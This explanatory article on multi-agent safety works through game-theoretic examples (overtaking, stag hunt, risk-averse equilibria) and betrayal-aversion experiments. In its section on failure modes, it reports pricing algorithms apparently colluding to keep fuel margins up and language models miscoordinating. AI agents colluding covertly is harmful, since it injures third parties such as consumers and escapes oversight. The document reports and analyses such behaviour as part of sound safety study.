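# Safety in multi-agent systems: accounting for the risks that other agents create

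## How one agent becomes a danger to another

In a multi-agent system, several agents act and the result for each depends partly on what the others do. An agent is a person, program or robot that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Cars on a road form such a system, as do trading programs in a market or software assistants working on the same files. Safety in multi-agent systems concerns the harm that other agents' choices cause to an agent or the people it serves. An agent can carry out a sound plan without error and still be harmed because another agent did something the plan did not allow for.

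Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although those systems will increasingly interact in use. Testing one agent alone cannot reveal a danger that arises only when two interact. Game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, provides the mathematics for describing such dangers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first put the theory into general form in 1944. A small traffic example can introduce most of its terms.

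### The overtaking game

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) describes two cars stuck behind slow tractors. Each driver can stay in lane and arrive late, or overtake and arrive early. If both overtake, they block the road and both lose a lot of time. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the first driver and the second is for the other driver.

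| | Other driver stays | Other driver overtakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First driver stays | 5, 5 | 0, 20 |
| First driver overtakes | 20, 0 | −50, −50 |

These numbers are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is for an agent. Researchers who train a program on such numbers call them rewards. A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing its actions, such as "always overtake". Game theorists call a strategy mixed if it chooses among several actions at random with set probabilities, as "overtake one time in ten, at random" does.

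Whether the first driver should overtake depends on the probability p that the other driver pulls out. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. It is called expected utility when the payoffs are utilities, which measure how much the agent cares about each outcome. Overtaking yields 20 with probability 1 − p and −50 with probability p, so its expected value is 20 − 70p. The expected value of staying in lane is 5 − 5p. If the other driver pulls out once in a hundred trips (p = 0.01), overtaking has an expected value of 19.3 and staying has one of 4.95.

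Variance measures how widely the payoffs scatter around that average, calculated as the average squared distance from it. For an action with two possible payoffs, the variance equals p(1 − p) times the square of the gap between them. The gap is 70 for overtaking and 5 for staying, so at p = 0.01 the variances are 48.5 and 0.25.

| Chance p that the other overtakes | Overtaking: average | Overtaking: variance | Staying: average | Staying: variance |
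| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 19.3 | 48.5 | 4.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 13 | 441 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.23 | 3.8 | 870 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.30 | −1 | 1,029 | 3.5 | 5.25 |

Overtaking has the better average until p reaches 3/13, or about 23 percent. A program trained only to raise its average reward, with a partner that pulls out once in a hundred trips, would learn to overtake every time. Over a thousand trips it would end up in about ten jams at −50 each, and its average would fall only from 20 to 19.3. The variance registers the same change much more strongly, from nothing to 48.5. (Slumbers and colleagues' own variances for this case, 47.6 and 0.32, differ a little because they let the first driver slip into the other action one time in a hundred as well. Their text also prints the probability as "0.01%" in places where the arithmetic needs 1 percent.)

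The table includes no chance events such as ice, engine failure or fog. When p is zero, both variances are zero, so all the danger comes from the other driver. Game theorists use the term strategic uncertainty for uncertainty about what other agents will do, as distinct from uncertainty about chance events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) surveys a branch of game theory that studies how players' choices depend on what they believe about one another and on how rational they are.

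So far the other driver's behaviour has been a fixed number. The usual way to model both drivers as reasoning is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Both drivers staying in lane is not an equilibrium, since either could go from 5 to 20 by pulling out, and neither is both overtaking, since either could go from −50 to 0 by dropping back. There are three equilibria. In two of them, one driver overtakes and the other gives way. In the third, each driver overtakes at random with probability 3/13. At that rate overtaking and staying have the same average payoff, so neither driver has a reason to change. But the two cars then block the road on about one trip in nineteen, and each driver averages 3.8, less than the 5 that both would get by staying in lane. An equilibrium is therefore not necessarily safe, or even good for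 the agents.

### Danger from chance and danger from an agent

If a rockfall that strikes on one trip in a hundred replaced the other driver and the payoffs stayed the same, no figure in the row for p = 0.01 would change. There is still a reason to treat the two dangers differently, because the probability of danger from the other driver may depend on what the first driver decides, whereas the probability of a rockfall does not.

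The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one traveller in ten on another, and cobras kill one in five on the third. Without a pursuer, the fugitive can simply take the safe bridge, because the risks from rocks and cobras don't depend on which bridge the fugitive chooses. The problem changes if an armed pursuer is on the far bank and can wait at only one bridge. The pursuer will expect the fugitive to take the safe bridge, so it is no longer safe. But the pursuer can also anticipate a switch to the rocky bridge, and then a switch to the one with cobras.

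The regress does have an end. If the pursuer wants only the fugitive's death, by whatever cause, the fugitive's best strategy is to choose at random, taking the safe bridge about 30 percent of the time, the rocks 33 percent and the cobras 37 percent. The pursuer's best reply is to watch the safe bridge most often, about 40 percent of the time, and the cobras least. The fugitive then has about a 60 percent chance of surviving, down from 100 percent without a pursuer. The fugitive should also use the most dangerous bridge most often, although a lone traveller should never use it.

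In the overtaking game, p, the probability that the second driver overtakes, can also change, even though few drivers intend to harm each other. If the second driver learns that the first always overtakes, the best reply is to stay in lane, and p falls towards zero. If the second driver learns that the first always gives way, the best reply is to overtake, and p rises. A cautious driver who saw from past records that p = 0.01 might choose to stay in lane for an expected payoff of 4.95, only for that payoff to fall towards 0 as other drivers learned to take advantage. Past frequencies are a much weaker guide when other agents can adapt to the choices based on them.

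Drivers' expectations can also cause a jam when neither driver is learning. Each driver would prefer to overtake while the other yields, and both arrangements are equilibria. If each expects the other to yield, both pull out, and each has chosen correctly given its belief. The fault lies in the combination of their beliefs, so an inspector who examined only one car would have trouble finding it.

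Other agents also make mistakes. Slumbers and colleagues note that people are prone to slips when carrying out an action, and that a trained program may take a rare but dangerous action, for instance if it keeps trying random moves after training has ended. They model these errors by giving every action of the other agent at least a small probability, however foolish the action looks.

The last difference, and the easiest to overlook, is that two cars may share a fault. If each of two cautious cars wrongly pulls out on one trip in a hundred, and the slips are independent, both pull out together on one trip in ten thousand. If the same glare on the same model of camera causes both slips, they pull out together on one trip in a hundred. Testing each car separately would not reveal the difference, because each has the same record in both cases. In the extreme case, the cars run identical programs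 with no random element and see identical roads, so they always do the same thing. It is then impossible for one to overtake while the other yields, which leaves only the outcomes in the table worth 5 each or −50 each.

### The stag hunt

In the overtaking game, the bold action is dangerous because the other agent may also be bold. In the stag hunt, another standard game, hunting the stag is risky because the other agent may not join in. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the story from Rousseau, who imagined hunters waiting together for a stag while a hare runs past one of them. Two hunters who hunt the stag together get 4 each, but one who hunts it alone gets 0. A hunter who goes for the hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

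Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has two equilibria in which the players do not randomise, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters do better in the stag equilibrium, but a hunter who thinks the partner will turn up with probability q expects 4q from the stag, which beats the certain 3 from the hare only if q is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and therefore puts q at one half, expects 2 from the stag and should take the hare. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant because a hunter who strays from it alone loses 3, while one who strays from joint stag hunting loses only 1.

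The players lack what Skyrms calls a measure of trust, and they need more of it as the group grows. Suppose that a hunt needs eleven hunters and fails if any one of them leaves. If each of a hunter's ten companions is 95 percent reliable, independently of the rest, all ten will stay only about 60 percent of the time. That is below the three quarters required, so a hunter who trusts every companion almost completely should still go after the hare. David Hume similarly observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they own together, but a thousand can hardly do it.

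In the stag hunt, one agent can harm another without doing anything aggressive. An agent that hunts stag is harmed when its partner prudently decides not to join. Making agents more cautious can therefore make them less safe for their partners, because a cautious agent is more likely to leave a partner to hunt stag alone.

### What goes wrong in shared environments

Both games are drastic simplifications, and researchers describe more varied failures in larger systems. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures into three modes, based on the agents' objectives and whether the agents are meant to cooperate.

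Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model to give way to emergency vehicles on the right and another to do so on the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers chose the conflicting rules on purpose, so the result shows how badly two sound conventions can combine, but not how often such conflicts will occur.

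They use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals when another outcome would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. The double overtaking, at −50 each, is a conflict, and so is the ruin of a shared fishery. In a test they cite of shared fishing, grazing and pollution, even the best language models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time.

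Cooperation between agents can harm others. If two drivers take turns overtaking, they get an average payoff of 10 each, compared with 5 if both stay in lane, and nobody would object. But when two petrol stations learn to keep their prices up together, motorists pay more. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion, meaning cooperation that the rest of us do not want, which is typically hidden and harms a third party. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The evidence is a pattern in prices, with no message or agreement that an investigator could point to, which is part of why such collusion is awkward for competition law.

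These modes depend on the agents' aims, but some other failures can arise under almost any aims because they come from how the agents are connected or what they have in common. The clearest example is congestion, where each agent's use of a shared space is harmless until too many use it at once. When Slumbers and colleagues turned their traffic example into a driving simulation, cars trained towards a Nash equilibrium pulled out immediately and crashed in about 40 of 50 test runs. The researchers attributed this to congestion in the middle of the road.

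Errors can also grow as they spread from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions that a reader model could answer correctly had fallen from about 96 percent to under 60 percent. GPT-3.5 was already old when they published, and a newer model might well lose less. But each rewriter saw only the previous version, so once a fact was dropped, later rewriters had no source from which to restore it.

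In a correlated failure, several agents fail at once from the same cause. Training a leading AI model costs so much that few organisations can do it, so many agents run on a small number of underlying models. Every agent built on one of those models shares its weaknesses at the same time. Adding a second agent to check the first therefore helps much less than it seems to if both miss the same problems.

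People who agree on all of this still disagree about what an agent, or its designer, should do. Some think it is sound to maximise the average payoff, and that an agent needs no extra caution if it counts the full harm of a jam and estimates p correctly. Others would have each agent accept a lower average payoff to reduce the variation in its payoffs that other agents cause, an idea that Slumbers and colleagues develop into what they call a risk-averse equilibrium. A third group distrusts the estimate of p and would prepare the agent for the worst behaviour it can plausibly expect from others. A fourth group wants a common rule for all drivers, such as a ban on overtaking into oncoming traffic, that limits the danger for everyone at its source.

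## The view that correct payoffs and beliefs are enough

When the other driver pulls out once in a hundred trips, a program that maximises its average reward overtakes every time. Slumbers and colleagues argue that this criterion is at fault, because expected utility is linear and so can give too little weight to a large but unlikely loss. Someone who accepts expected utility would instead say that the numbers in the table are wrong. On this view, an agent is already as cautious as it should be if its payoffs reflect what each outcome is worth and it has sound beliefs about what others will do. A further penalty would count the same danger twice.

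### What a utility measures

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from an agent's preferences between gambles. They assumed that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences are never circular. They also assumed that if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Finally, if it prefers one gamble to another, it must keep that preference when a coin toss may replace either of them with the same third gamble. They proved that an agent whose preferences meet these conditions behaves as though it had given every outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest average utility. The preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

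A utility is therefore a record of which gambles an agent would accept. Suppose a driver declines to overtake when the other driver pulls out once in a hundred trips, although arriving early is worth 20 and staying in lane is worth only 5. Staying has an expected value of 0.99 × 5, or 4.95. The expected value of overtaking is 0.99 × 20 plus 0.01 times the payoff for a double overtake, which is less than 4.95 only if that payoff is below −1,485. So −50 was the wrong payoff for this driver. In general, if the other driver pulls out with probability p, the break-even payoff is −15(1 − p)/p, which is −135 for once in ten trips and −14,985 for once in a thousand. A rarer collision has to be worse to justify giving way, but a fatal one might well be bad enough.

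In their table caption, Slumbers and colleagues refer to large delays. A payoff of −50 may be about right for a delay, and a driver who accepts a delay on one trip in a hundred to arrive early on the other ninety-nine is behaving sensibly. Overtaking looks reckless because the reader pictures a crash, as the researchers do when they explain their concern, but a crash should have a payoff lower than −50.

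Risk aversion, the willingness to give up some average payoff for a less dangerous spread of outcomes, fits into the same framework. Suppose the numbers in the table are rewards, such as minutes saved, and the driver's utility for a reward r is −e^(−0.08r), so that each further minute lost lowers utility by more than the one before. The utilities of 20, 5, 0 and −50 are then about −0.20, −0.67, −1 and −54.6. At p = 0.01 overtaking averages −0.75 and staying −0.67, so this driver stays in lane, without any change to the rewards or added rule about variance. Expected utility ignores risk only when an agent maximises average reward, treating the reward itself as utility. Many trained programs do this, so the criticism is fair when applied to them.

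### Two drivers with the right payoffs

Correct payoffs also change what happens between two drivers who reason about each other. If a double overtake costs each of them L, and p is the probability that the other driver overtakes, a driver is indifferent between overtaking and staying when 20(1 − p) − Lp = 5(1 − p), which gives p = 15/(15 + L). In the original game, L = 50, so p = 3/13 and both drivers overtake in about 5.3 percent of meetings. A larger L makes double overtakes much rarer.

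| Payoff if both overtake | Each driver overtakes | Both overtake | Each driver's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −50 | 23.1% | 1 meeting in 19 | 3.85 |
| −500 | 2.9% | 1 meeting in 1,179 | 4.85 |
| −1,485 | 1% | 1 meeting in 10,000 | 4.95 |
| −10,000 | 0.15% | 1 meeting in about 446,000 | 4.99 |

The frequency of collisions falls faster than the damage from each one rises, so the average damage per meeting also falls, from 2.7 points in the top row to 0.02 in the bottom one. These drivers are responding to the damage a collision would do, and none of them dislikes variance.

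At equilibrium, each driver overtakes at the rate that leaves the other driver indifferent between the two actions, so that rate depends on the other driver's payoffs. If a manufacturer corrects the collision payoff in its own car from −50 to −1,485, while the other driver's stays at −50, the corrected car still overtakes at a rate of 3/13 and the other driver's rate drops to 1 percent. Collisions become rarer, at one meeting in 433, but this is because the other driver has become more careful, which the manufacturer might not expect. Neither driver has a reason to keep to these exact rates, since at equilibrium both actions have the same expected payoff.

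The equilibria in which one driver always overtakes and the other always stays in lane have a worse weakness. They remain equilibria however bad a collision would be. The overtaker is certain that the road is clear, so even a collision payoff of −1,000,000 does not affect the decision. Real drivers make mistakes, and game theorists have several ways of allowing for them.

### Allowing for other agents' mistakes

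In 1975, Reinhard Selten introduced the idea of giving every action some small probability, imagining that every player's hand trembles. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some sequence of trembles shrinking towards zero, each player's strategy remains a best reply to the others' trembling strategies.

Suppose the road ahead is so busy that overtaking alone gives a payoff of only 5, the same as when both drivers stay. One driver overtaking while the other stays is still a Nash equilibrium, because the overtaker gains nothing by staying instead. But the overtaker now takes a risk for no benefit, and any chance that the other driver overtakes by mistake (a "tremble"), however small, makes staying better. So only the equilibrium in which both stay is trembling-hand perfect.

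In the original game, Selten's test is too weak to rule out the risky equilibrium. Overtaking remains optimal as long as the probability of a tremble is below 15/(15 + L). The test lets that probability shrink to zero, so the equilibrium passes whatever L is. Slumbers and colleagues use this equilibrium as an example of one that is trembling-hand perfect but still exposes a driver to a large variance.

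An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't have to let the trembles vanish, however. If drivers pull out by mistake once in a hundred trips, it can keep the rate at 1 percent. Suppose a collision costs each driver 2,000. Overtaking is then worth at most 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −0.2, compared with 4.95 for staying, and it is worth even less if the other driver pulls out more often. Staying is therefore best whatever the other driver intends, and the only equilibrium is for both to try to stay in lane. Both drivers staying was not an equilibrium in the original table. The right payoff and error rate are enough to make it one, which is about the best argument for this view.

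In Selten's definition the size of a tremble need not depend on what the mistake costs. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, from 1995, makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In its usual form, the logit, an agent chooses action a with probability

P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / Σ e^(λU(b))

Here U(a) is the expected payoff of action a given how the others behave, and the sum runs over all the actions b open to the agent. λ measures how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 it chooses all actions with equal probability, and as λ grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. The agents are in equilibrium when each one's probabilities are the logit response to everyone else's. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, point out that this can equally be read as fully rational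 agents playing a randomly disturbed version of the game.

A driver with λ = 0.1 overtakes 82 percent of the time when sure that the other will stay in lane, and 0.7 percent of the time when sure that the other will overtake. If both drivers have this λ and behave alike, each overtakes about 34 percent of the time and they block the road in 11 percent of meetings, twice the Nash figure. With λ at 1, they block it in 6 percent of meetings. Drivers can now also block the road in the arrangement with one regular overtaker. That driver overtakes 79 percent of the time and the other 2.5 percent, so both pull out in 2 percent of meetings.

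In 1988, John Harsanyi and Selten addressed uncertainty about which equilibrium the other player has in mind. Their method for comparing two equilibria calculates what each player would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, then multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, a hunter loses 1 by being the only one to leave the joint hunt and 3 by being the only one to stop hunting hares. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

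In the overtaking game, the risk-dominance calculation ends in a tie. The overtaker would lose 15 by dropping back and the other driver would lose 50 by pulling out, so the product is 750 whichever of them overtakes. The tie breaks if one driver would lose more in a collision. If the second driver is on a motorcycle, with a collision payoff of −500, the product is 7,500 when the motorcyclist gives way and 750 when the car does. The risk-dominant equilibrium therefore has the more vulnerable road user yield, which is prudent but not obviously fair. Slumbers and colleagues note that if none of a game's equilibria is robust to risk, the risk-dominant one won't be either. With the original payoffs, both drivers staying in lane is not an equilibrium, so a rule for choosing among equilibria can never recommend it.

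### Where the payoffs and beliefs come from

All of this assumes that somebody knows the correct payoffs. In practice, a designer trains a program on values such as 20 for an early arrival and −50 for a jam because they look reasonable, without asking passengers which gambles they would accept. Defenders of the view can reply that a wrong reward should be corrected, and that the alternatives also require someone to choose a number. Slumbers and colleagues admit that with their variance penalty, it may be hard to know before training how a given weight will affect the average payoff.

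The reply is sound, but it understates how easily a correction to the payoffs can fall short. At p = 0.01, a designer who raises the penalty for a collision twentyfold, from 50 to 1,000, still gets a program that overtakes on every trip, because overtaking averages 9.8 and staying averages 4.95. The program stops overtaking only when the penalty passes 1,485, and then it stops entirely. The designer has to choose this penalty, perhaps without ever having seen a collision.

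The belief p is just as hard to obtain. If the other driver pulls out once in a thousand trips, there is a 37 percent chance that a thousand training trips contain no example, and a program that merely counts will then set p at zero. Defenders of expected utility answer that an agent should instead start from a spread of possible values for p and revise it as evidence comes in. If an agent begins by treating every value as equally likely, its estimate after n trips on which the other driver stayed in lane is 1/(n + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. With a collision payoff of −10,000, this agent doesn't overtake until it has a record of 666 clean trips, so its ignorance alone makes it careful. But this caution depends mostly on the starting assumption, and the record loses its value if the other driver is meanwhile learning to respond.

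Some theorists doubt that an agent must have a p. Their standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, uses one urn with equal numbers of red and green balls and another with unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single belief about the unknown urn justifies this, because red and green can't both be less than 50% likely. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, note that game theorists have traditionally assumed that agents can assign a probability to every uncertainty, and call the assumption empirically unrealistic. They add that many researchers regard a dislike of unknown odds as perfectly rational. If that is correct, a reasonable agent may have no p to put in the formula.

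An equilibrium also protects an agent only while the others play their equilibrium strategies, and there is little reason to expect that they will. Mazumdar and colleagues review many experiments in which people did not play their Nash strategies. The participants optimised imperfectly and avoided risk, and some of the studies suggest that neither trait alone explains how they played. Programs may not do better, because finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, even for two players.

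Defenders of this view can easily reply that expected utility doesn't require equilibrium. An agent can choose its best action against any belief, including the belief that the other driver is drunk. But the choice is then only as good as the agent's estimate of p, and without equilibrium the agent loses its only method for predicting a driver it hasn't watched.

### When a person decides instead of chance

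An agent that maximises expected utility treats a rockfall and a careless driver alike if they have the same probability and the same payoffs. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people do. Decision makers in a laboratory at Harvard Business School could take a sure $10 or a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In the trust version, another participant chose the outcome of the gamble, and earned $22 by leaving the decision maker with $8 but only $15 by splitting the money evenly. In the second version, a draw of marbles decided the outcome, with the same payments to both participants. The third version also used marbles but paid only the decision maker.

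Without knowing the odds, each decision maker named the lowest chance of winning $15 they would accept, and got the gamble if the actual chance was at least that high. The actual chance was about 29 percent, the share of participants in the trust version who had chosen the even split. For someone who cares only about average money, the break-even chance is 2/7, also about 29 percent, no matter who or what decides the outcome.

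The experiment had 145 participants, 85 of them decision makers. On average, the decision makers asked for a 37 percent chance when the marbles affected only themselves, 32 percent when the marbles also set someone else's payment, and 54 percent when a person decided instead of the marbles. The fair comparison is between 54 and 32 percent, because the payments in those versions are identical, and that gap is too large to plausibly be random variation.

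Bohnet and Zeckhauser explained the gap within von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework. They argued that getting $8 because someone chose to cheat you is a worse outcome than getting $8 through bad luck, so it has a lower utility. They called the difference a betrayal cost. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues repeated the experiment with 688 students in five more countries and compared the results with the American ones.

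| Country | Chance demanded when a person decides | Chance demanded when marbles decide | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

The gap has the same direction in all six countries. It is statistically significant in four, with Switzerland the weakest case, but not in China or Brazil, though the groups were small. Bohnet and colleagues also give a formula for how much betrayal itself lowers utility. It assigns a utility of 1 to the good outcome, 0 to the bad outcome by chance and −b to the bad outcome by betrayal. Someone who demands a chance s from the marbles should then demand (s + b)/(1 + b) from a person. The averages across all six countries are 0.40 for the marbles and 0.55 for a person, so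 b is one third. Being cheated therefore lowered the average participant's utility by a third of the difference between winning and losing by chance, on top of the loss itself.

Expected utility can accommodate betrayal if an agent may value the same physical result differently depending on what caused it. But almost any pattern of choices will then fit some set of utilities, so the advice to "get the payoffs right" rules out almost nothing.

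It is also uncertain whether betrayal explains the gap. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found the reverse. They gave students at Cornell University $5 to keep or hand to a stranger. If handed over, the money became $20, and the stranger could keep it all or return $10. The same students also decided whether to bet $5 on a lottery. The experimenters told them the odds of getting $10, which were the same for the stranger and the lottery. When the odds were 46 percent, a losing bet on average, 54.3 percent of students trusted the stranger and only 28.6 percent took the lottery. When the odds were 80 percent, 70.0 percent trusted the stranger and 77.5 percent took the lottery, a difference that chance could explain.

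Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people who name their conditions in advance can treat betrayal as a distant possibility, while people facing a particular partner dislike showing distrust. In another of their experiments, over 60 percent handed over the money when they already had a partner, compared with about 35 percent when they would be given one only if they chose to trust. Their lottery paid only the student, so generosity might account for part of the result. They doubt this, because in a related study a payment to someone else raised the share who gambled from 25 to only 28 percent.

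Li and colleagues challenged the method that Bohnet and Zeckhauser used. Someone who maximises expected utility will name the same threshold whatever they think the actual odds are. Most people do not maximise expected utility, and their guesses about strangers may well differ from their guesses about marbles. Li and colleagues constructed numerical examples in which attitudes to unknown odds, together with reasonable beliefs, reproduce the original gap without any aversion to betrayal. They then ran a trust experiment that measured those attitudes separately, and found no betrayal aversion.

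They did find that people distinguish less sharply between likely and unlikely outcomes when the outcomes depend on someone's trustworthiness. Their participants preferred to bet on chance when a good outcome was likely, and on a person when it was unlikely. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's figures tend in the same direction, but their students knew the odds, so the explanation can't be quite the same.

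*Group identity and betrayal* (Polipciuc, 2022) reviewed earlier experiments. Many had found betrayal aversion, most of them with the original method. Most of the studies that kept the chance of a good outcome equal in both versions, and told participants so, had found no significant role for it. One exception is *What you don't know won't hurt you* (Aimone and Houser, 2025), the online edition of a 2012 experiment that separated aversion to betrayal from aversion to losses. In Polipciuc's own two experiments, which used a stricter design adapted from Aimone and Houser's, students showed betrayal aversion a month after joining randomly assigned groups but none seven months later.

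For someone designing an agent, the cause of the gap matters more than its size. If people mind betrayal itself, a designer acting for them should lower the payoff for harm that another agent inflicts knowingly. If they are only wary of unknown odds, lowering that payoff is the wrong correction, because the problem is with the probability p.

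## The view that agents should penalise the risk others cause

Designers rarely train agents on rewards that are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. A designer can try to correct the rewards, or can keep them and change the agent's objective so that it gives up some average reward to depend less on what other agents do. Slumbers and colleagues took the second approach with their risk-averse equilibrium (RAE), and other researchers have proposed alternatives that avoid some of its faults.

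### Average payoff minus variance

Suppose an agent is choosing a mixed strategy and has a belief about the other agent's mixed strategy. Slumbers and colleagues give each strategy the score

r = u − γ · Var

Here u is the average payoff, Var is the variance that the other agent's random choice produces, and γ sets how heavily the agent penalises that variance. The agent averages over its own random choice first, so only the other agent's choice makes the payoff vary. It then takes the strategy with the highest score among those that give every action a probability of at least ε, a small number such as 0.01. This minimum plays the same role as Selten's trembles, except that it doesn't shrink to zero. Two strategies form an RAE if each has the highest score against the other.

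In the overtaking game, when the other driver pulls out once in a hundred trips, always overtaking scores 19.3 − 48.5γ and always staying scores 4.95 − 0.25γ. Staying is better once γ exceeds about 0.30. (Slumbers and colleagues give 0.32, because they round the averages to 20 and 5 and use slightly different variances.) If the other driver pulls out only once in a thousand trips, γ has to exceed 3.1. The penalty therefore has the same weakness as a corrected collision payoff, because it must be larger when the danger is rarer. The floor limits this problem. With ε at 0.01, the agent always treats the other driver as at least 1 percent likely to pull out, however many trips it has seen without that happening. The safety of the result therefore depends on the designer's choice of both γ and ε.

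The driver can also mix the two actions by overtaking on a random share x of trips. The driver then averages 5 + 15x when the other stays and −50x when the other pulls out. The gap between these averages is 5 + 65x, and the variance in the score is p(1 − p) times the square of that gap. Overtaking half as often therefore removes much more than half of the variance, so mixing can score better than either pure action. At γ = 0.30, where the two pure actions score equally, the best strategy is to overtake on about half of all trips. The best share falls to the 1 percent floor only when γ is close to 2.

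When both drivers reason this way and behave alike, the equilibria are as follows.

| γ | Each driver overtakes | Both overtake | Each driver's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Nash) | 23.1% | 1 meeting in 19 | 3.85 |
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 1 meeting in 156 | 5.38 |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 1 meeting in about 1,120 | 5.24 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1 meeting in about 3,200 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 1% (the floor) | 1 meeting in 10,000 | 5.09 |

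Surprisingly, although each driver is willing to sacrifice some average payoff, both average more than at the Nash equilibrium, as the last column shows, because each gains from the other's caution. This depends on everyone being cautious. Among drivers with γ = 0.5, a driver who cared only about the average would overtake every time and collect 17.9 per trip.

Unequal equilibria also persist until γ nears 2. In one of them, at γ = 0.5, one driver overtakes on 27 percent of trips while the other stays at the floor, and they block the road in one of every 376 meetings. Once γ is near 2 or higher, the only equilibrium is for both drivers to stay in lane as often as the floor permits.

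Slumbers and colleagues prove that, against a given opponent, no other strategy reaches the same average payoff with less variance. Varying γ therefore traces what investors call an efficient frontier, a curve showing the least variance available at each average payoff. They tested this on random games with 100 and 500 actions, built so that some actions pay well only if the other player matches them. Other equilibrium methods reached similar averages with more variance, though given the proof, this mostly confirms that the software works.

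The value of γ also can't be interpreted without the units of the payoffs. If a designer records time in seconds instead of minutes, every payoff becomes 60 times larger and every variance 3,600 times larger, so the designer must divide γ by 60 for the agent to behave as before. Using the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, instead would remove the problem. Slumbers and colleagues keep the variance because it makes the search for the best strategy a quadratic programme, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly.

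### Whose randomness counts

If agents penalise all variance, including the variance they cause themselves, a game can have no equilibrium. This is a reason to count only the variance that others cause. The distinction may still seem arbitrary, since a passenger suffers equally from a jam whichever agent's random choice led to it.

Suppose two players each show a coin. The first wins 2 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. The second wins 1 if the coins differ. If either player is predictable, the other can exploit it, so both must randomise in any equilibrium. Now let the first player subtract γ times the whole variance of the payoff, including the part due to the player's own randomising. Randomising between two actions adds variance, so it scores worse than at least one of them unless both have the same average payoff and the same variance. In this game, heads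 and tails have the same average payoff only if the second player shows heads a third of the time, and then the variance is 8/9 for heads and 2/9 for tails. The first player therefore never wants to randomise, and the game has no equilibrium for any positive γ.

According to Slumbers and colleagues, Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou studied this problem in general in 2010 and found that almost none of the games they adjusted for risk in this way has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and that small errors in reading the payoffs would probably upset any that exists. Mazumdar and colleagues add that even deciding whether a game has one can be NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in all cases. Penalties such as variance cause the problem, and an agent that expresses its caution through a curved utility function avoids it. Expected utility is linear in the agent's own probabilities,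 so when two actions are equally good, every mixture of them is just as good.

An RAE avoids the problem differently. It counts only the other player's choice as risk, so mixing lowers the variance. If the first player shows heads a third of the time, the average payoff is 2/3 whatever the second player does, so the variance from the second player's choice is zero.

The proof that an equilibrium exists uses a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to every point of a closed, bounded and convex set a collection of points in the same set. If each collection is non-empty and convex and the rule makes no sudden jumps, at least one point belongs to its own collection. Here a point is a list of strategies, one for each agent, and the rule assigns to it all the lists of best replies, so a point that belongs to its own collection is an equilibrium. Best replies exist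 because the score is continuous and the set of allowed strategies is closed and bounded. Continuity also rules out jumps. Each collection is convex because the average payoff is linear in an agent's own probabilities and the counted variance curves upwards, so any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. This last step fails when an agent's own randomness counts against it.

An agent that counts only the risk from other agents' choices ignores the risk from chance events, because the payoff table includes only their average effect. If rocks fell on one trip in a hundred and an overtaking car then lost 50, the table would list 19.3 for overtaking. The agent would see no variance and overtake every time, although it would hold back for a driver who pulled out just as often. A driver, unlike a rock, may respond to what the agent does, but variance at a fixed p doesn't measure that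 response. For games with many steps, Mazumdar and colleagues give the agent a separate aversion to chance events.

### Finding the equilibrium

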